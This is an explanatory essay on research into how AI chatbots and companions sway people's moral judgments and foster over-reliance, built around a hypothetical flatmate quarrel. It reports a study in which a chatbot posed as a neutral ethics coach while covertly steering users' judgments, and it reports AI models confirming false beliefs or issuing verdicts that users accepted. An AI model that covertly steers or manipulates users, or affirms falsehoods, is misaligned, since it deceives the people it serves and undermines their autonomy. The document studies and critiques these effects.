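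Wolff's other studies extended this result. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people. When the AI and the human disagreed, people did not consistently side with either, and their choices depended more on what the advice said and how helpful they found it. People who had already decided often changed their minds if the advice opposed their decision. Wolff concludes that advice serves as a mental shortcut regardless of its source. But in the first study, ChatGPT wrote the advice under both labels, so the study shows that the label matters little but does not test whether AI and human advisers are equally persuasive when they write their own advice.

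A longer relationship with the adviser did not clearly change the pattern. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work with a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose first without advice, then after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and finally after the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths.

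The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets (48 percent), at almost the same rate whether it came from the robot or the human. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. In the robot group, the share of cadets who justified their choice by the number of lives saved fell from 49 to 22 percent between the two recommendations, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 percent.

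Few cadets wrote that they were simply following the assistant. They may have weighed each argument as they heard it, or followed the advice and then borrowed its reasoning to explain themselves. The second change is also hard to interpret because most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and everyone heard that recommendation last. It may have persuaded them, or made them feel free to return to their original view. Some cadets may also not have formed a strong bond with their assistant over the three months. One who had a human assistant wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's name for the assistant.

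In an earlier experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. People earned more money for reporting higher numbers, and nobody could tell whether an individual had lied. Some people first read advice from GPT-J, a language model that predates ChatGPT.

| Advice from the AI | Average reported roll |
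| --- | --- |
| None | 3.98 |
| To be honest | 4.00 |
| To lie | 4.59 |
| To lie, with a notice that an AI had written it | 4.61 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, so people lied somewhat even without advice. Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them lie less. Human-written advice had similar effects.

This suggests that people follow advice selectively. They responded to the advice that gave them an excuse to lie when lying paid, and to the advice that upheld a rule in Wolff's life-and-death dilemmas, where nobody gained anything. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a companion's influence on Dana may also depend on what she already wants. She might readily accept a comment about fairness if she was looking for permission to be angry.

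### The same facts with different values

The advisers in these experiments recommended an option outright, so none of the experiments isolates framing. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing so in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked people in the US to rate whether defence spending should fall or rise, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three gave accurate information about the budget, but one emphasised domestic needs such as education and healthcare and favoured cuts, another favoured increases, and the third was neutral.

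The two slanted chatbots moved opinion in opposite directions among the 336 people in the analysis. People were more receptive when the framing fitted their politics. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of them became firmer in their original position. Similarly, Dana might become more determined to refuse if she cares strongly about fairness and the companion keeps talking about harmony.

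Wise and colleagues conclude that framing can influence people without misinformation. However, two of their chatbots also had an outcome to promote, so the experiment doesn't fully separate framing from open advocacy. The researchers left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, including those who sent fewer than six messages. If people who disliked a chatbot's slant tended to stop early, the remaining participants would have been easier to persuade.

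### A "neutral" coach with a hidden direction

The experiment that most closely resembles this situation is reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot was instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while secretly pushing people's moral judgments in a set direction. It was told to do this through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal the direction.

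Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong took part in a laboratory session and a follow-up:

1. They read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).
2. After rating four of the acts, they discussed each with the coach for five minutes. After rating the other four, they chatted with another bot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.
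3. After each chat, they rated the act again and said how likable and convincing they had found the chatbot.
4. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

If the first rating was below 5, the coach tried to raise it by pointing to factors such as foreseeable harm. If it was above 5, the coach tried to lower it by pointing to factors such as the pressure the person was under. If it was 5, the coach picked a direction at random.

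The averages below are for the 26 people whose ratings the coach tried to move in both directions.

| Conversation | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coach argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages are more reliable than the published effect sizes, some of which don't match the test statistics. For example, one comparison of 51 people has a t value of 3.514, which would normally correspond to a d of about 0.49, but the published d is 0.181. According to the abstract, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

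Participants rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can find a chatbot no more convincing than another and still realise that it is taking a side.

### Regression to the mean

The larger problem is that the first rating determined whether the coach tried to raise or lower the next one. Suppose a man's settled opinion of the manager is a 5, but his mood makes him equally likely to answer 3 or 7 each time. If he starts with a 3, the coach tries to raise his rating. His next answer will again be 3 or 7, so on average it will be 5, a rise of two points even if the coach has no effect. If he starts with a 7, the coach tries to lower his rating, and his next answer will on average be two points lower. Both changes would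 look like successful persuasion.

This is regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, so the scores that follow tend to be more moderate. The comparison with unrelated chats can hide this effect because rises in low ratings and falls in high ratings cancel out in that group's average.

A simple formula estimates how large the drift would be:

expected second rating = overall average + r × (first rating − overall average)

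Here r is the correlation between two ratings of the same act by the same people, with no persuasion in between. The overall average was about 5.4. If r were 0.8, an invented but reasonable value, the expected ratings without any persuasion would be:

lenient direction: 5.4 + 0.8 × (7.49 − 5.4) ≈ 7.07

strict direction: 5.4 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 5.4) ≈ 3.63

The actual ratings after the chats were 7.10 and 4.44, so regression to the mean could explain all of the move towards leniency but only about a third of the move towards strictness.

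Teng and colleagues addressed this objection in a supplementary analysis. They divided the ratings from the unrelated chats into those that had started above 5 and those that had started below it. Neither set changed reliably during the session, whereas the ratings that the coach had tried to move did. The difference was fairly clear for the strict direction (p = .008) and borderline for the lenient one (p = .045). This comparison is good evidence that regression to the mean does not explain the whole immediate effect.

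Their reply is weaker for the two-week result. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the high ratings from the unrelated chats also fell (p = .005), while those the coach had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But ratings that nobody had tried to lower were falling, so the gap between the two sets was narrowing. The supplementary analysis compares the second rating with the third, but it would need to compare the first with the third to show how much of the effect remained.

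The discussion itself may also have changed people's views, because only the conversations with the coach were about the acts. Someone who gives the manager a 9 and then talks about him for five minutes might think of an excuse for him without any pressure, and someone who gives him a 2 might think of the colleagues he passed over. Since the coach always pushed ratings towards the middle, a balanced conversation could have produced a similar pattern.

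A new experiment could solve both problems by assigning the coach's direction at random, regardless of the first rating, and adding a group that discusses the same acts with a balanced chatbot. Measuring what people do would also help, since even ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not change consistently in Teng and colleagues' study.

### Must every coach steer?

A designer might respond by removing any hidden aim and telling the companion to be neutral. There is an argument that this can't work:

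1. A companion can't mention everything, so each comment selects some considerations and leaves out others.
2. The selection can change what a person decides.
3. No selection is neutral, because judging what is worth mentioning requires values.
4. Therefore, any companion that comments steers the person.

The first premise is hard to dispute, especially for feedback given as people act, which often has to fit into a sentence or two. The experiments by Wise and Teng support the second premise for judgments made right after a conversation, but provide much less evidence about later decisions.

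The third premise is more controversial. Some philosophers have proposed a "Socratic" AI that only asks questions and promotes no values of its own. Lang (2025) doubts that this is possible in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, because something has to determine which questions the AI asks. Asking Dana "What do you want Jonas to do?" frames the quarrel as a negotiation, while "What does living together mean to you?" frames it as part of a relationship. Dana is free to answer either question as she likes, but the choice of question can still influence what she thinks about.

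The conclusion follows if "steers" means only that the companion has some influence, but not if it means that every companion pushes people towards a particular outcome, as Teng's coach did. A comment about fairness might make Dana firmer today, and a comment about Jonas's shifts might make her gentler tomorrow, without the designer preferring either result. Lang argues that the question is usually how to influence people, since an adviser with no influence would be useless. Designers can make that influence easier to resist in at least three ways.

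#### Disclose the influence

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI seems to have little effect. It did not change how much people lied in Leib and colleagues' experiment, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning labels about an affirming AI did not reliably reduce its influence. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias.

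A more specific disclosure might work better. If the companion says "I'm looking at this as a question of fairness," Dana can see what kind of consideration is missing and ask for it, whereas a general warning about bias leaves her to guess which way the bias runs. None of these experiments tested a disclosure attached to each comment. Even if it didn't change her reply, it would make her aware of the framing so she could object to it.

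#### Offer several framings

The companion could give Dana both comments and let her decide which matters more. Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisers present competing values together, after seeing how readily the cadets moved from one recommendation to the next. Their experiment did not test this, because the cadets always heard one recommendation at a time.

Two framings still leave things out. A choice between fairness and peace omits Dana's sleep, her lease and the possibility that she doesn't much like Jonas. The order and wording of the framings could also favour one side. Adding more has limits too, because a companion that gave three points of view on every reply would soon be tiresome. But if the two framings support opposite choices, Dana at least learns that there is something to weigh.

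An AI that disagrees with people might broaden their thinking too, but the evidence is limited. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports that groups with a contrarian AI teammate used more language about care than control groups did, but not reliably more than groups with a supportive AI. Care was the most common moral theme in every condition, so the increase does not show that the groups considered a wider range of values.

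#### Use the person's own values

A companion could choose its framings to fit Dana's values, just as it can tie its corrections to her goals. If she has said she wants to be honest and stay on good terms with people, it could ask whether her sharp reply did both. The question would still influence her, but it would be based on her own values. Wise and colleagues' results suggest she would also be less likely to resist that influence.

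Framing comments to fit the user's own values makes the influence easier to justify, but not necessarily weaker. That fit can make the framing more persuasive, and a dishonest designer could exploit this. The approach also assumes that the companion knows which values are the user's own.

### The Anchoring Problem

People's values change, and they don't always live up to the ones they have. Lang calls the difficulty this creates for a personalised adviser the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adapt to whatever they currently say they value or want to become. The first policy can keep people tied to values they have outgrown, while the second can help them talk themselves out of anything difficult.

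Suppose Dana told the companion in March that she wanted to stop holding back her anger and speak up early. In June, when Jonas has left his pans in the sink again, she says she has decided to be more easygoing. Lang distinguishes three explanations for this kind of conflict between stated goals.

| Explanation | In Dana's case | What the companion should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It misunderstood her | She only ever meant speaking up at work | Correct its record |
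| Her values have changed | She has come to care more about a calm home | Accept the new aim |
| She still holds the old value but finds it hard to follow | She is afraid of the conversation | Help her notice this |

Dana could say "I'd rather let it go" in all three cases, and she might not know which explanation was true. Lang's own example is a lapsed vegetarian who tells the adviser she doesn't identify with vegetarian values. She may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse for something she would still regret.

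Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and can question the other's. The companion could question a change in Dana's aims but would not overrule her. It might ask what had changed since March, how she felt when she imagined raising the subject, and whether she had ever spoken up despite being nervous. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change, the more questions it would ask. Feeling that she had let herself down would suggest that Dana still held the old value, while finding her earlier aim foreign would suggest a real change.

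Neither sign is conclusive. Lang gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. A companion that held Huck to his stated values would have told him to turn Jim in. Dana's reluctance to confront Jonas could be cowardice, or it could be the first sign that she understands him better than she did in March.

Lang's proposal is philosophical, and his article doesn't test it with users. In co-reasoning, an articulate person could easily justify an excuse, while someone less articulate might struggle to defend a genuine change. Lang acknowledges that people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions may need a different design.

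The companion could also create the values it claims to find in a user. Lang warns that users may believe what an AI tells them about themselves because it seems to know more than they do, and then begin to live up to the description. He suggests that a cautious companion should by default stick to factual claims and present them with as little bias as it can. For example, it could quote Dana's exact words from March, with the date, and ask whether she still agrees with them. Saying "You told me you were tired of being a doormat" would be worse if she had never used the word "doormat".

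## Reliance and over-reliance

Suppose Dana starts checking every message to Jonas with the companion before she sends it. This is reliance, because she uses its comments to decide what to do. The reliance is appropriate if she acts on the good comments and ignores the bad ones. It becomes over-reliance if she follows or depends on the companion more than the quality of its comments or her own interests justify. Emotional dependence need not involve advice. Dana would be emotionally dependent if she could no longer calm down after a quarrel without talking to the companion, even if its replies were sensible.

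### Weight of advice

When a question has a numerical answer, researchers can measure how much advice changes a person's estimate by asking for the estimate before and after showing the advice.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say Dana thinks Jonas does 40 percent of the housework. The companion puts it at 60 percent, and she settles on 55.

weight of advice = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

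A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Dana moved three quarters of the way, which is over-reliance only if the advice deserved less. If neither she nor the companion tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, statistics gives the weight that works best in the long run:

best weight = (Dana's typical error)² / [(Dana's typical error)² + (companion's typical error)²]

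If Dana is typically off by 20 points and the companion by 10, the best weight on the companion's estimate is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, so she relied on it slightly too little. If both are typically off by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5, so she relied on it too much. Learning that Jonas actually does 45 percent would not show which is true, because a good adviser can be wrong in a single case.

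The measure requires the person's answer from before the advice, but if a companion comments early, the person may never form one. It also requires numerical advice, so it can't be applied to a comment like "Tell him what you want instead."

### Following good and bad advice

When a question has a right answer, researchers can count how often people follow bad advice separately from how often they reject good advice. In this invented example, two people each get 80 good suggestions and 20 bad ones.

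| | Good suggestions followed | Bad suggestions followed | Total followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 75 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 75 |
| Second person | 55 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 75 |

Two people can each follow 75 of 100 suggestions but differ in how well they judge them. The first judges them almost perfectly, while the second follows every bad suggestion and rejects 25 good ones. A warning that made both people follow less advice could leave the first worse off.

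Nobody can fill in such a table for Dana's decision about whether to move out, because if she leaves and is happy, she still won't know how staying would have gone. Emotional support has the same problem. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that there is no wrong output to mark where reliance becomes excessive. They look instead at how a person relies on the AI, and call it over-reliance when the use becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the person's autonomy.

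### Does following most advice show over-reliance?

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6 percent of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. It is tempting to conclude that they relied on it too much. The argument would go like this:

1. People follow most of the personal advice that an AI gives them.
2. People who follow that much advice are not checking whether it is good.
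3. Some of the advice is bad, or wrong for the person who gets it.
4. Therefore, people follow advice that they should have rejected.

The first premise rests on self-report. The second is the weakest, because someone who checks advice carefully will still follow most of it if most of it is good, like the first person in the table. Landes and colleagues found that people do some checking. Participants turned against a recommendation when the reasons given for it were absurd, but they often deferred when nothing looked wrong.

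The third premise is almost certainly true of any adviser. But a few bad suggestions don't establish over-reliance, because people might reject exactly those. To show over-reliance, a study would have to vary the quality of the advice and test whether people followed the worse advice less often. One harmless way to do this would be to give some participants advice written for a stranger with a different problem. If people followed it as often as advice written for them, they would not be checking whether it fitted their own problem.

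A low rate of following advice would not rule out over-reliance either. Dana could ignore 19 suggestions about the pans and follow the twentieth, to give notice on her flat, without thinking about it.

### What people can do once the help stops

Another sign of over-reliance is that people do worse alone than if they had never had the help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tools or without AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of answers. The experiment ran in four 90-minute sessions at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

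| Compared with students without AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results in practice, with the AI | 48% better | 127% better |
| Results afterwards, without it | 17% worse | About the same |

The researchers said students with GPT Base had used it as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor result is just as important for coaching companions. GPT Tutor users did more than twice as well during practice as students who practised on their own, but only matched them on the test, as KQED reported in *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

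Newer experiments with 1,222 people extend the finding beyond school mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports that AI help improved people's results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Once the help was removed, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. If so, a companion that always had a reply ready for Dana might make her less willing to sit through an awkward silence with Jonas and think.

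None of these experiments tested coaching in daily life, where the companion leaves the person to act. A companion that asks Dana what she wants to achieve is more like GPT Tutor, and one that gives her a finished sentence is more like GPT Base. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* supports this distinction, concluding that AI mentoring can help students regulate their own learning if it focuses on strategy and reflection and doesn't supply answers.

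Losing a skill is not always harmful, however. Few people mind that they can't navigate by the stars now that they have GPS. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Who's in Charge?* and argue that a lost skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Working out what to say to a flatmate is probably such a skill.

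### Reliance in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work for Anthropic. The team distinguished three ways a conversation could distort what a person thinks or does.

| Kind of distortion | A severe case | A milder case with Dana |
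| --- | --- | --- |
| Of reality: the person comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | It agrees that Jonas leaves the pans out to punish her |
| Of value judgments: the AI's values replace the person's own | The person leaves moral judgments to the AI as a matter of course | She asks it whether she is a bad flatmate and accepts the answer |
| Of action: the person acts against their own values | The person hands over many decisions in different areas of life | She sends Jonas a message it wrote, though it doesn't sound like her |

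To protect privacy, AI models did the reading:

1. A small model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk, including vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority.
3. The model described the behaviour it had found, and software grouped similar descriptions.
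4. A model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

The ratings measure a conversation's potential to cause distortion, whether or not any occurred. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. A coaching companion for quarrels would deal entirely with the riskier topic of relationships.

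Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer. The person seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower limit, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also push the figures up. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce a rate of 0.05 percent. The published check doesn't rule this out. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

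The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, consistent with other studies in which people preferred affirming AI. Ratings were well below average when users seemed, often from their own expressions of regret, to have acted against their values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A designer who relied on ratings would therefore miss users who had become convinced of something false, such as that a flatmate was persecuting them.

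### Asking for permission and verdicts

One summary by Sharma and colleagues describes people who said things like "may I" and "tell me what to do" to the AI about daily routines, money and relationships. Another describes people who consulted it before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Some users called it "Master", although a few of these exchanges were role-play. More often, people who treated the AI as an authority saw it as an expert or mentor, as many people would see a coach.

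Users asked for verdicts, such as "am I wrong" or "did I handle it correctly", especially often where the AI might replace their moral judgment. The AI answered confidently, sometimes calling a partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and users rarely objected. They pushed back somewhat more often when the AI told them what to do, but many still accepted complete scripts for romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later said the message "wasn't me".

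Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person's own values don't support. They don't count it as a harm in itself, since patients defer to doctors and some adults choose relationships in which the other person decides. Dana could reasonably ask the companion whether a message sounds hostile, but if she asks whether she is allowed to be annoyed, no expertise could make its answer better than her own.

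A companion that comments on every reply could encourage this habit even if it never tells Dana what to do. Once she expects a verdict after each message, she could easily start asking for one before she sends it. She would still send her messages herself, but she might stop sending any that the companion hadn't approved.

### Conversations on companion apps

Nguyen and colleagues studied reliance on apps made for emotional companionship. They analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They used earlier research to compile two lists, one of 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and one of 35 harms, such as distress, lost autonomy and withdrawal from other people. Three to five people coded each conversation.

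At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5 percent. The first figure does not mean that most users relied on the AI too much, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy" was enough to count. Clearer warning signs were rare. Five people suggested that they didn't need to talk to others, and one returned to the app compulsively. Five conversations contained 60.7 percent of the user messages that showed any of the behaviours.

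The behaviours and harms often occurred together, partly because the lists overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms, so the same message could easily count as both. The individual cases are more informative. In one, a man asked a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and eventually wrote, "Do you think I should just keep living as I am from here?"

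Teenagers describe both benefits and drawbacks of the same apps. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush. A coaching companion should have this kind of effect on life outside the app. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

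Others wrote that they were giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One student did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it, because they kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. That student's grades alone would not have shown a problem.

### Coaches and disrupted lives

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains the finding most directly relevant to coaching. The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of interactions. The model then identified the AI's role in each, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and any signs of behavioural addiction.

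One of these signs was harm to the person's offline relationships or personal goals. It appeared in 25 percent of interactions with a coach, compared with 19 percent with a guardian and 17 percent with a friend. Coaches were also associated with benefits such as personal growth.

The 25 percent is a share of the interactions that people chose to write about, not a share of coach users. Suppose a coaching companion disrupts the lives of 100 out of 1,000 users. If 30 percent of those 100 post about the companion, and 10 percent of the other 900 do, there will be 30 posts that describe disruption and 90 that don't. Disruption would appear in 25 percent of the posts, although it affected 10 percent of the users.

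The difference between roles could also come from selection, if people with a disappointing coach are more likely to post than people with a disappointing friend. People whose lives are already in trouble may also be more likely to look for a coach. The coding is uncertain too. The model's accuracy for signs of addiction was 0.80 in a check of 40 interactions, and this particular sign may have been easier to find in conversations with a coach because they are often about goals and relationships.

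The posts can still show that these experiences occur and how people make sense of them. They give designers a reason to ask whether a companion that helps with one part of a user's life is harming another. The teenagers' posts can't show how common these harms are either, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for signs of attachment and distress and told the model to prioritise quotations about dependence. To find out whether companions acting as coaches disrupt lives more than those acting as friends, researchers would have to recruit people before they start using a companion, assign its role at random and follow everyone, including those who never post.

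### Offering help at the right moment

A companion could reduce reliance by speaking only when the person needs help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested such timing in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* with 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. A finger sensor measured changes in sweating, and software tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the combined signal passed a threshold, the system offered a language model's explanation, which people could accept or refuse.

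After each question, the three versions adjusted their threshold for offering help in different ways. The aligned version offered help more readily after someone answered wrongly without help, and less readily after someone refused an offer. The misaligned version did the opposite, and the third changed its threshold at random.

| | Aligned | Random | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers accepted | 67.6% | 44.4% | 38.8% |
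| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

People also found the aligned version more efficient and more concerned with their interests. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but that is compared with a calibration round that everyone did first. The effect of the timing is the difference in accuracy between the versions, which was 7 to 11 points.

All three versions used the same sensors, so the results show the value of learning from people's answers and refusals, not of measuring sweat. That makes the method hard to apply to Dana's quarrels, because the companion could learn from her refusals but has no correct answers from which to learn when she should have accepted.

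A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that people relied on the help appropriately. Most participants said they accepted help when they were unsure, which is sensible. But one saw no reason to refuse it even when certain: "No matter how sure you are, it's better to be more sure." Accepting help with a quiz question takes a few seconds, but someone who took the same attitude to every message to a flatmate would never send one without asking for help first.

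### What developers tell their models

*Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of it.

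OpenAI's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what someone values. Faithfulness and agency can conflict. If Dana tells the companion to write all her messages to Jonas from now on, her instruction is clear, but following it might leave her less able to speak for herself.

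A written rule doesn't guarantee that an AI will follow it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick among them. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the ones it picked took over the person's judgment about as often as replies picked without it.

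Anthropic's standard would also be hard for a coaching companion to apply, because the companion would have to guess what Dana would endorse on reflection. Asking her would help, but her answer might depend on when it asked. Just after a quarrel, she might want it to write every message, then a week later wish it had made her try first.
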